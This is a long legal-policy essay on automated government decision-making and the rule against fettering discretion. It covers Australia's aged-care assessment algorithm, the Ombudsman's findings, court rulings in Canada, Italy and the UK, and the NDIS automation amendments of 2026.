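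In March 2026, opposition senator Paul Scarr objected in *Senate Speech* that the user guide ruled out overrides but section 81-10 did not mention them. He also complained that nobody had informed the parliamentary committee responsible for scrutinising such rules.

The absence of the word "override" does not settle the matter, because a rule that assigns a level to everyone who meets certain criteria does not need to prohibit exceptions. Officials can make exceptions only if the legislation allows it. The age limit for food-stall licences would work the same way. Scarr's point would be much stronger if the Rules only required delegates to consider the tool's result, because they would then still decide the level themselves.

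The structure of the Rules gives the Department some support. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), section 81-10 came under the heading "Classification levels and criteria", which suggests conditions that determine a level more than factors for an official to weigh. A heading is weak evidence, though, and the Ombudsman's view counts for more. He found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He criticised the Department on many other points, so he was unlikely to accept its position on this one uncritically.

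The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) requires assessment organisations to follow its guidance, but states that it is not legal advice on how to interpret the legislation. If the Act and the Rules gave delegates a discretion, the manual could guide how they used it but could not by itself remove it.

Suppose an assessor interviews a man named Ken and thinks he needs level 5. The tool gives him level 4, and the delegate approves level 4 because the manual requires it. The lawfulness of that decision depends on the Rules:

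- If Ken meets the criteria for level 4 and the Rules allow no departure, the delegate had a duty to approve level 4. There was no discretion to fetter, however good the assessor's reasons were.
- If the Rules let the delegate choose a level after considering the tool's result, the delegate has fettered that discretion by treating the manual as binding. A court could send the case back so that someone considers level 5.
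- If Ken meets the criteria for level 5 and the software produced level 4 because of a programming error, the delegate has applied the wrong test. Ken does not need anyone to make an exception, because the Rules already entitle him to level 5.

The Department's reading rules out a fettering claim but not a claim based on a programming error. The Department's instructions make such an error harder to catch because they equate the tool's outcome with the criteria in the Rules, which delegates have a legal duty to apply. Robodebt's compliance officers also had a manual that directed them away from the question in the statute, and following it did not make their decisions lawful.

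The provision in the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 on applying "a rule or policy" without regard to the merits covers only discretionary powers. If the Rules fix the level, the delegate has no discretion and the provision does not apply, even if "a rule" could be read to include a legislative rule.

An assessor still exercises judgement at an earlier stage, in deciding how well Ken manages at home and which of 11 clinical questionnaires to use. A delegate who notices a wrong answer can return the tool to the assessor for correction, and the 2026 manual contains new guidance on how to do this. This is a proper way to fix a mistake, but an assessor who changed accurate answers to reach a preferred level would be evading the Rules.

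Ken could also ask the Department to reconsider the decision, provided he asked within 28 days of receiving notice of it. If the Department is right about section 81-10, the reviewer could correct Ken's answers but would have no more power than the original delegate to depart from the level they produced.

### The equations outside the Rules

On 19 October 2025, an official wrote in an email that the Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm, but that the equations for the compounding factors, which make up the third layer, "are not specified in the Rules". These are regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from past data. The official added that the government had taken the same approach with its algorithm for classifying people in residential care.

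The equations are the weakest part of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's legal position. Delegates must follow the criteria in the Rules because those criteria are law, but an equation in the Department's software is not law merely because the Rules mention the factors it uses. The Department also told assessors that it would regularly review and update the algorithm. If officials can change the equations, and therefore people's funding, without amending the Rules, the equations look much like policy. A claimant could then argue that a delegate must be willing to consider whether the equations suit the individual case, even if the first two layers are binding.

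The Department could reply that legislation need not print every formula it relies on, and that the Rules validly make the equations part of the prescribed method. Under section 14 of the Legislation Act 2003, however, rules can normally adopt an outside document only as it stands when the rules commence, unless the parent Act lets them include later changes. A court would have to decide whether the Rules adopt the equations, which version they adopt, and whether the Act permits updates. The claim is arguable and more promising than an attack on the whole scheme.

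A claimant who wanted to attack the whole scheme could argue that section 81-10 is invalid. The 1977 Act covers administrative decisions but not the making of legislation, so a direct challenge would probably rely on section 39B of the Judiciary Act 1903. The claimant could also challenge their own classification on the ground that the rule behind it was invalid.

The wording of section 78 makes such a challenge difficult. If Parliament provided for rules about "methods", it is hard to argue that the rule-maker had no power to prescribe a scoring method. The claimant might answer that Parliament wanted a delegate to decide each person's level, which must leave the delegate something to decide. But officials often have to decide whether someone meets fixed criteria. In the *Hangan* case on social security debts, officials had to determine whether the conditions for a debt existed, though they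 could not choose whether to impose one.

Arguing that the rule is unreasonable would also be difficult, because Australian courts seldom strike down delegated legislation on that ground. The claimant would need strong evidence that the algorithm produces results no sensible rule-maker could have intended, and individual complaints are unlikely to be enough.

If Scarr is right that nobody warned the scrutiny committee, the omission would not normally invalidate the Rules, but it would weaken the usual reason for allowing a legislative rule to be rigid. English courts accept strict Immigration Rules partly because Parliament has a chance to reject them. The Australian Parliament can disallow most rules of this kind, but its members can use that power properly only if they know a rule will stop assessors from correcting the result.

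A successful legal challenge might not give delegates any discretion. If section 78 allows them to classify people only by prescribed criteria and methods, a court that struck down the method would leave them unable to classify anyone lawfully until the minister made new rules.

Press coverage of the Ombudsman's report in October 2026 did not mention a court or tribunal ruling on any of these arguments. The Department's legal reasoning is hard to assess because the Department withheld passages of the released papers as legally privileged.

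### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the Department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. This finding does not mean that any decision was unlawful. An ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot set decisions aside.

His most striking criticism was that the Department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He added that the Department had not understood what legal framework it was meant to create.

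Anderson's criticism does little to support a fettering claim, because he accepted that assessors currently have no authority to replace the result and recommended new legislation to provide it. His criticism might otherwise suggest that the Department had misread its own Rules and that delegates had a discretion all along, as the Dutch benefits office did under the Awir. It also doesn't show that the override disappeared by accident. There is evidence that the government chose to remove it before the 2024–25 Budget, so officials may have had a clear policy but poorly understood the law needed to carry it out.

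Anderson also found that the Department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. He said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

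A year earlier, the official who wrote about the missing equations had called the algorithm "not a black box model" and said that independent experts could examine it. That description could be accurate, since the algorithm may be simple enough for a statistician to check, but outsiders could not check it while the Department withheld the equations. The Department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Until they can, someone in Ken's position will struggle to find out whether the software has followed the Rules.

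The Department also had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. If an assessor is unqualified, the algorithm may produce a poor result from their answers, but they would not be a good choice to override it either.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson said many outcomes were inappropriate, and an industry body, Ageing Australia, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These cases are a good reason to test the algorithm, but nobody can work out an error rate from these cases because people with bad results are the most likely to complain.

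Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, said the government had ignored the lessons of Robodebt. The comparison is fair on transparency, but the two systems are quite different on legality. Robodebt officials claimed debts without evidence and against the terms of the Act. Aged-care assessors collect evidence about each person, and legislation at least appears to authorise the Department's use of it.

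### The case for consistency

The Department defends the algorithm by arguing that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive similar funding. It also notes that the money is limited. The argument for consistency is serious because, if two assessors would give Ken different levels, letting each override the tool makes his funding depend partly on who visits him.

An override could also affect people other than Ken. If assessors mostly use it to raise levels, either the programme costs more or other people wait longer. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

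Consistency is less valuable if the algorithm consistently awards too little. The Hindustan Times article argues that developers should first have compared assessments with the care people actually needed, then checked whether that care produced good results. There is no public evidence that they did so. They relied instead on experts' estimates of how much support a person would need. The article also says the algorithm may award systematically less than experts would, but gives no figures. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

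The Department defended the tool by citing the 2023 pilot and the 2024–25 assessments, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Data on this scale can help statisticians estimate the weights in an equation, but they do not show whether a person at level 4 gets enough help to stay at home safely. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists waiting times, the cost of services and flaws in the tool among the problems that too often speed up older people's decline.

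Even with this evidence, delegates would have no choice under the existing Rules, so critics of the algorithm have tried to get the legislation changed.

### The override bill and the escalation route

Ruston introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill in June 2026. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. HelloCare (2026) reported that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment.

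The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it on 2 July despite the government's opposition. It still needs to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislative changes to allow an override, so the bill had apparently not become law by then.

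The government has preferred narrower exceptions. By June the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after Scarr and others raised their cases. The pathway makes the rules less harsh for people with that diagnosis, but it does not let officials consider equally urgent cases outside that category.

On the day the Senate passed the bill, Rae promised a new layer of human oversight for contested decisions (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Assessors would be able to refer to the Department any results they thought wrong. The Australian Greens objected in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* that this would help only in "outlier" cases.

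On 16 October the government announced a stronger form of review for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. Anderson recommended a broader power that would let delegates themselves substitute a decision whenever the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The Department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its own escalation process.

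Escalation faces a legal difficulty because, if section 81-10 leaves a delegate no choice, a more senior official has none either. Under the existing Rules, a reviewer could correct a wrong answer or a software error, but would need a new legal power to give Ken level 5 when he meets the criteria for level 4. The government might be able to create that power without a new Act. Section 78 allows the Rules to prescribe "procedures", which could perhaps include a decision by a clinician, and the government amends the Rules often. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) had reached compilation number 10 by 1 August 2026.

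Once officials have such a power, the rule against fettering applies to it. Today the Department can probably tell assessors never to use the override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. If the Senate's bill became law, that instruction would be unlawful because it would tell assessors to ignore a discretion Parliament had given them. Under the government's narrower route, the Department could issue guidelines on which circumstances count as exceptional, but its reviewers would still have to consider people whose circumstances the guidelines had not anticipated.

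## Court rulings on automation in Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom

Critics of Australia's aged-care algorithm complain that software decides people's cases, that outsiders cannot check how it decides them, and that fixed rules give some people absurd results. Courts in other countries have dealt with similar complaints. A Canadian judge considered whether it mattered that an immigration officer had used software. Italian judges reviewed an algorithm that sent teachers to posts hundreds of kilometres from home, and English judges reviewed a benefit formula that could count two months' wages in one month. None of the successful claimants won because an official had fettered a discretion.

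### Chinook and a refused work permit

Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications. It runs on Microsoft Excel and displays application data in spreadsheets so that an officer can work through many files quickly. The department maintains that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions, but some applicants suspect that it influences the outcomes.

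The law firm Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023) summarises the best-known challenge, *Haghshenas v Canada*, a Federal Court case about a refused work permit. The applicant argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence, in the form of the Chinook software, and therefore breached principles of administrative law. Justice Brown rejected the argument. He accepted that artificial intelligence had helped to assemble the material, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. In his view, the court had to consider whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and the use of software did not change either question.

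The BC Injury Law blog's headline on the case, *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions*, overstates the ruling. Brown found that software had not decided this permit application, so he did not hold that software may make such decisions. He also accepted the description of Chinook as artificial intelligence, which the department disputes, so the case is weak authority on what a machine-learning model may do.

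The Canadian work permit ruling is not about fettering either, because the immigration regulations impose a duty rather than a discretion. An officer must issue a permit if the applicant meets certain conditions, one of which is that they will leave the country when their stay ends. The officer has to make a judgement about the individual to decide whether that condition is met. An officer who used a spreadsheet's output in place of that judgement would fail to make the decision the regulations require, much as Robodebt's compliance officers did.

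### Proving that software settled the outcome

To show that an officer merely approved what the software produced, an applicant needs to know what the officer saw. In *Ocran* (2022), a challenge to a study-permit refusal, the government had neither kept the Chinook spreadsheets nor put them in the official record. It filed an affidavit in response to the complaint that this made the record incomplete. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the court dismissed the case on other grounds without deciding whether the record was incomplete. Until a court decides this, applicants may have to prove how an officer used a spreadsheet that no longer exists.

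The most direct evidence of fettering would be the officer's own words, like the refusal letter in *Hippolyte* or the note on Deanna Amato's Robodebt file. Staff instructions can also help, since a manual that forbids officers to depart from the system's result removes the need to prove what happened in each file. Standard refusal wording is weaker evidence, because an officer can read a file carefully and still choose a stock sentence.

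Sometimes the wording of a refusal plainly does not fit the file, for example if an officer writes that an applicant has no family at home when her husband and children live there. The applicant could probably get that refusal set aside as unreasonable without proving anything about Chinook, which is the strength of Brown's approach. The approach helps much less when a refusal sounds plausible but nobody opened the applicant's documents.

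Statistics might show whether an automated tool fetters officials' discretion. Until 2020 the British government sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated them red, amber or green. An officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior officer. Daly quotes figures in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* showing that about 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones. Campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory and irrational, and the government withdrew it.

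These figures would not prove that the rating decided any individual application. Red applications may have been weaker from the start, and almost half of them succeeded, so officers could clearly depart from the rating. Stronger evidence for a claimant would be pairs of similar applications that received different ratings, or records of how long officers kept each file open and how often they disagreed with the system. The agency holds those records, and a court that considers the software's role irrelevant has little reason to order their release.

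Canada also has a separate system for sorting some temporary visa applications. As Daly described it in 2020, an algorithm identified simple applications and the system automatically approved the applicants' eligibility, while officers handled the more complex ones. The people with a reason to sue are those the system did not approve, and the government can respond that an officer handled their applications.

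### The algorithm that posted Italy's teachers

In Italy, Law 107 of 2015 authorised the education ministry to hire large numbers of teachers on permanent contracts. Applicants ranked all of the country's provinces in order of preference, and the law required the ministry to go through each person's list in that order. Nobody disputed that an algorithm had assigned the posts. According to a report in the newspaper Il Messaggero, relayed by Blitz Quotidiano, some 71,000 people waited until midnight on 1 September for the result, and about 9,000 received an offer.

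A group of upper-secondary teachers from the Bari area received permanent posts in what the ministry called phase B, but in distant provinces, in lower-secondary schools and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, lower-ranked teachers got jobs in their home province and chosen subject. The group complained that they could not find out how the algorithm worked, that the ministry had given no reasons, and that no official had looked at their individual situations.

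A regional court dismissed their case in 2016, but the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, allowed their appeal in April 2019. In *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), the judges were positive about automation in general and thought agencies should normally be encouraged to use it for large volumes of standardised applications that depend on verifiable facts and involve no discretion. Automation saves time and excludes careless or dishonest officials, and the judges connected these benefits to the constitutional duty of good administration.

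They then treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form. Like any such rule, it had to be reasonable, proportionate and public. The ministry had to explain it in terms that citizens and judges could understand, including who designed it and how, what data it used and what priorities it applied. Judges also had to be able to review the whole process, from the algorithm's construction to its input data.

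The ministry had not met this standard. It was impossible to understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts, and the court held that this alone made the procedure defective. It added that the results seemed irrational and in conflict with the law's rule about following each teacher's preferences. Some of the unfairness may have come from filling posts in two phases, which would have caused problems even with perfect software. But the teachers did not have to separate the effects of the phases from those of the code, because the ministry's failure to explain the procedure counted against it.

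The teachers already had better posts by then because in 2017 the court had ordered the ministry to consider more than the automated result and offer them suitable local jobs. The final judgment confirmed those assignments.

### Whether Italian agencies may automate discretion

In a passage of the April judgment that bears directly on fettering, the Consiglio di Stato wrote that an agency cannot hand discretion over to software, so it must exercise it when it designs the tool. The algorithm may not leave any choices open and must give a reasonable answer for every possible case, however unlikely. The agency must also balance the competing interests in advance and keep testing and updating the algorithm.

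The Italian judges wanted designers to anticipate every case. This is hard to reconcile with the common-law rule in *British Oxygen*, which relies on officials to listen to people whose cases a policy did not anticipate. No designer can foresee every case when a power depends on special circumstances, such as the Dutch benefits office's power to reclaim less from victims of fraud. Testing and updates help later applicants but may come too late for the person whose case exposed the problem.

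The court considered the subject again in December 2019, in a case about a later round of transfers. Teachers hired in phase C had again been sent far from home, although there were vacancies in the provinces they had chosen. A regional court had ruled for them, partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm, when computers should only assist an administrative procedure. The ministry replied that the algorithm was simply its own instructions translated into mathematics.

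In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, the judges of the Consiglio di Stato rejected the ministry's objections but took a more permissive view of automation than the regional court had. They saw no reason, in principle or in practice, to confine algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. They also questioned how sharply discretionary and non-discretionary decisions can be distinguished, since every official decision involves some checking of facts against the law's purposes. They thought discretionary decisions could benefit from automation too, especially those that depend on technical expertise.

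The court attached two minimum conditions to any use of algorithms in public decisions:

- People must be able to find out in full how the algorithm works and what criteria it applies. A software supplier cannot rely on commercial confidentiality to prevent this.
- The decision must be attributable to the body that holds the legal power, and that body must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful.

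For the second condition, the judges drew on article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits fully automated decisions. Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* identifies three principles in this phase of the case law: transparency, non-exclusivity (an algorithm may not be the sole basis for a decision) and non-discrimination. Azzena (2021) lists two companion rulings from the same day, nos. 8473 and 8474, among the cases in which the administrative courts developed these terms.

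The April and December rulings are compatible if an agency makes its choices at the design stage and an official then takes responsibility for the results. But an official who checks that a result is logical and lawful does not necessarily have the power to make an exception to a sound rule. A system could therefore meet the December conditions and still be what a common-law court would call a fetter. The judges' comments on discretion also went further than the dispute required, because in both cases they described the postings as a procedure based on objective criteria. They did not have to apply their conditions to a decision such as whether to forgive a debt.

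### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. A computer calculates each award using wage data that most employers send to the tax authority. Each award covers a one-month "assessment period", which starts on the same day of the month as the person's original claim. Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 bases earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period".

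Some claimants, including parents, also have a work allowance, the amount they can earn before their benefit falls. In 2018 it was £192 a month for a single parent who received help with housing costs. Each pound earned above the allowance reduced the award by 63 pence.

Suppose Leah, a single parent, earns £800 a month and qualifies for a maximum award of £1,000. Her employer pays her on the last day of the month, or earlier if the banks are closed, and her assessment period also starts on the last day of the month. The period from 28 February to 30 March 2018 includes both her February wages and her March wages, which are paid early, on 29 March, because of the Easter weekend. The next period, which runs to 29 April, includes no wages.

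| Paydays in the period | Wages counted | Reduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £800 | £383 | £617 |
| Two | £1,600 | £887 | £113 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £1,000 |

Leah would receive £1,234 in benefit over two ordinary months, but £1,113 when her payday moves. She loses £121, which is 63 per cent of the work allowance she cannot use in the period with no wages. Someone with her dates would have lost an allowance four times in 2018, costing them £484 over the year. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with similar dates, estimated her own loss at about £500 a year.

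Johnson and three other single mothers took the government to court. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose described how the swings in income had left them with overdrafts and rent arrears. Claire Woods had been reluctant to accept a promotion because two of the larger salary payments in one period would have wiped out her award. The women could not solve the problem themselves because employers would not run a separate payroll for them, and a new claim kept the old dates unless the person had gone more than six months without the benefit. The number of people affected was uncertain, but may have been as high as 85,000.

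### Why the claim was about irrationality

The women had won at first instance because the judges read regulation 54 as requiring an adjustment when wages plainly belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal reluctantly disagreed. It held that the words "based on" referred to specific adjustments elsewhere in the Regulations, such as for work expenses. If officials also had to work out which period each payment belonged to, they would have to do so for bonuses, commissions and builders' lump sums too. Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation, and Rose thought the court could take that purpose into account when interpreting the wording.

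On this reading, officials had a duty to count both payments, so they had no discretion to fetter. Regulation 61 lets them set aside an employer's data if it is late or wrong, but the data about these women was accurate. The Secretary of State did have a choice, because she could have added an exception to the Regulations. The claimants argued that her refusal to do so was irrational, meaning outside the range of decisions a reasonable minister could make. Irrationality is much harder to prove than fettering, because the court has to examine the substance of the choice and not just whether the decision-maker was willing to listen.

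Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the problem to the design of the Universal Credit computer system. This is partly right, because the rules were written for a computer, but the software applied regulation 54 correctly, and a clerk applying it by hand would have had to send Leah the same £113.

### What it would cost to change the computer

The government's main defence was that an exception would damage an automated system on which it had already spent £1.3 billion, with another £1 billion to come. One official said that rebuilding the part of the system that calculates awards would cost at least £7.35 million, and another put the cost of changing assessment periods at many hundreds of millions. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half, so a single round of corrections for 85,000 people would take 127,500 hours.

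The Court of Appeal accepted that automation mattered because it saved money that could go towards benefits and let awards respond quickly when someone's circumstances changed. But Rose did not believe the program could not be modified. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and a computer can recognise two similar payments from the same employer. The government had already amended the Regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012 officials had told a minister they were working on a way for the system to flag unusual changes in earnings.

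The court held that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved. Rose relied on the problem's arbitrary effects, the number of people it affected and the way it discouraged work, which the benefit was meant to encourage. Lord Justice Underhill agreed but stressed that the decision depended on the case's "own very particular circumstances".

The government did not appeal. In October 2020 it introduced regulations that let officials move a wage payment into a different assessment period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. If officials may choose when to use that power, the rule against fettering now applies where it previously could not. The judgment also helped people with older awards. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and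 told the government to remake them.

### Sharon Pantellerisco's missing £44

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother, at the minimum rate of £8.21 an hour. Universal Credit claimants have their total benefits capped unless they earn a minimum amount in the assessment period. The Regulations set that amount at 16 hours a week on the minimum rate, converted to a calendar month, which came to £569.23. Pantellerisco worked those hours, but her employer paid her every four weeks, so in eleven months out of twelve the computer counted only £525.44, about £44 too little. The cap then cost her about £490 a month.

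In the High Court case *R (Pantellerisco) v SSWP* (2020), the claimant's case originally included an argument that wages she had earned but not yet received should count as income. While the judge was preparing his decision, *Johnson* ruled out that reading of regulation 54. He then applied the reasoning in *Johnson* to her case and held that the result was irrational. He thought the technical difficulty had largely disappeared because employers' returns already stated how often they paid each worker.

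The Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) reversed his decision. Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, wrote that the two cases were only superficially similar. Johnson's employer paid her monthly, as the system was designed for, but the banking calendar occasionally put a payment in the wrong period. Pantellerisco's pay cycle never matched the monthly period on which the whole benefit depended. To help her, the government would have had to either return to a test based on hours worked or treat her as having received money she had not. Ministers had deliberately chosen to use actual receipts, and both Houses of Parliament had approved the Regulations.

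The judges also treated the government's evidence very differently in the two cases. In *Johnson* the court examined detailed claims about cost and rejected them. In *Pantellerisco* an official raised general concerns about fluctuating pay and people with several jobs. Underhill acknowledged that the official had not developed these points in detail, but found that they showed a real risk to the system's reliability and that this was enough. He explained that the difficulty involved the principle of using actual receipts as well as the programming. That distinction is fair, but it means that a government may do better by defending the rule than by arguing that the software would be expensive to change.

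### Where the rulings disagree

A ministry might score applications for a home-repair grant with an unpublished formula and have an official sign the refusals. Under *Haghshenas*, an applicant in Canada would have to show that the refusal was unfair or unreasonable, and the formula's role would not help her by itself. In Italy she could win because nobody had explained the formula to her, even if its result was correct. The English benefit rulings offer little guidance on secrecy, because the claimants in those cases could read the rule and do the arithmetic.

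The courts also differ on whether it matters who made the decision. Brown was satisfied once he found that an officer had made it. The Italian judges required a responsible body that could check the algorithm's work. If courts enforce it, this is a stronger condition than Brown's, because an officer's signature does not show that anyone could have checked that work. In the Universal Credit cases, everyone accepted that a computer calculated the awards. Replacing it with an official would not have helped the claimants, because the official would have had to apply the same regulation.

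The courts differ most sharply on how to handle cases that a rule's designers did not foresee. The Italian court's April ruling requires the designers to have provided for such cases in advance. *Johnson* required the minister to change the rule, but only after four claimants had proved that its effects were common, severe and arbitrary. Neither approach gives an individual the hearing that someone affected by a policy is due under *British Oxygen*.

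## Laws that allow or forbid computers to exercise discretion

A legislature can specify whether software may exercise a discretion, instead of leaving courts to decide from general principles. In August 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law that expressly allows it in the national disability scheme. Germany and Finland have general rules against fully automating discretionary decisions. The two approaches differ less in practice than they appear to, because the Australian law requires officials to turn a discretion into fixed conditions before a program can apply it, and the German ban has large gaps.

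### Australia's deeming provisions

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is one of Australia's deeming provisions. It lets the department's Secretary use computer programs "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions" under social security law. The result "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 has much the same effect for the corporate regulator, which registers business names.

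Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that federal Acts contained 46 such clauses as of 2024. Their paper, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, is a submission to a Senate committee from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They complain that Parliament added the clauses one at a time, often without any safeguards.

These clauses deal with the mental-process requirement in *Pintarich*, so someone whose business name a program refuses to register has a decision to challenge.

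The clauses are much less clear about discretion. The words "any purposes" in section 6A are wide enough to cover both calculating a fortnightly payment, which is mostly not discretionary, and waiving a debt, which is. But the section does not specify how a program should consider special circumstances, or whether it may ignore them. It also does not repair other legal errors. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt, but treating the Secretary as the person who raised a debt could not supply the missing evidence that the debt existed.

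### The disability insurance amendments

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, and costs more than A$50 billion a year. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to cut the scheme's growth and reduce fraud, and one part of the bill allows automation. *Introduction into parliament*, from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, records that Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and that it received royal assent the next day. The automation provisions of the resulting Act, No. 66 of 2026, were due to start a week after assent.

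The government explained those provisions in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Under the new section 59B, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for computer programs to take "administrative action", which includes making all or part of a decision. The law treats the action as the chief executive's own "for all purposes". So far this is an ordinary deeming provision. The unusual part is that the program may also make an "evaluative determination", which means any of three things:

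- "a discretion being exercised";
- "an evaluative judgement being made";
- "a state of mind being formed".

Brennan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly authorised automated discretion before. Section 6A may already have allowed it implicitly, so the main novelty is that Parliament addressed the point directly.

Some evaluative determinations involve little evaluation. Under section 45A of the NDIS Act, for example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, on the approved form and in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so it falls within the definition, but a program can check all three conditions against a database. For a provision like this, the new words do little more than remove the *Pintarich* problem, though they matter more where an official could choose between two lawful outcomes.

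### Turning a discretion into conditions

Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" under section 59D. This public document lists particular circumstances and the result that follows from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the determination "must always be made" in the specified way when those circumstances exist, that a computer can establish whether they exist, and that the instrument is consistent with how the chief executive could decide personally.

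The memorandum describes the result as a decision tree. The answer is always yes if a case has circumstance A, B, C or D, and always no if it has E, F, G or H. Any other case goes to a person. The government gives the example of a claim for cheap, routine equipment. The program could approve the claim if the price is below a set limit, the item is on an approved list and the purchase fits the participant's plan. An official considers any claim that fails one of these conditions.

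On this account, the chief executive exercises the discretion beforehand for a whole class of cases, and the program only detects which cases belong to the class. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum accordingly claims that "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances" stay with humans. That is a fair description of how the instrument should work, but it depends on the chief executive having judged the circumstances correctly. A program can refuse every case with circumstance E without harming anyone if they all deserve refusal, but if one in a thousand has another feature that should change the answer, that person will be wrongly refused under the instrument.

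The instrument is also, in effect, a policy. The chief executive must publish a draft seven days before making it, and must then put the final version on the federal register. The government added the draft requirement after concerns at the Senate inquiry. But Parliament cannot disallow the instrument, which the government describes as administrative. The chief executive can therefore write a rule that a program must apply every time, without the parliamentary check that helps to justify Britain's strict Immigration Rules.

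### Which decisions a program can make

The Act initially allows automation under four sections of the scheme's legislation. Three concern claims and payments. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day and says, correctly, that it cannot do this by hand. The fourth, section 33, covers what goes into a participant's plan under the older planning system. The government says it wants programs to sort supports into groups under this section, but the Act lists the whole section, so the chief executive could lawfully propose automating more than that.

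The minister can add any other provision of the NDIS Act by legislative instrument, which Parliament can disallow. If the provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Officials are considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency. Brennan and colleagues object that the power would in theory permit "total automation of the NDIS". They wanted Parliament itself to approve each provision, after the government had shown that the system worked. The government replied that it had left out provisions for which it had not yet done the design work. This is a reason for caution about automating them, but it doesn't explain why a minister, instead of Parliament, should later decide whether to add them.

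Another part of the Act may affect discretion more. From April 2027 the agency is due to start moving participants to plans whose budgets come from a method set out in NDIS rules. The method can include formulas and maximum amounts for particular supports, and can refer to agency documents that officials update from time to time. The Act expressly authorises any delegation of law-making power that this involves, and requires the minister to publish the documents on the agency's website. The aged-care department has no such clear answer on whether its unpublished equations were part of the law. If a valid formula in the rules sets a participant's budget, there will be no discretion over the amount to fetter, whether a person or a program does the calculation.

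### Who can correct the program

The chief executive may replace a program's action after concluding that the action "is not correct or preferable", and can backdate the change to the day of the original action. This power is wide because it covers lawful but unwise results as well as wrong ones. But the chief executive cannot delegate it. The government gives accountability as the reason, and points out that the automation powers are the only ones the chief executive is expressly barred from delegating.

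Brennan and colleagues think this will turn the chief executive's office into a bottleneck, and they seem to be right. If programs decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in ten thousand wrong, the chief executive would have 66 errors to correct every day. They add that the Act imposes no duty to consider a request for substitution, so an affected person would come to the chief executive "as a supplicant".

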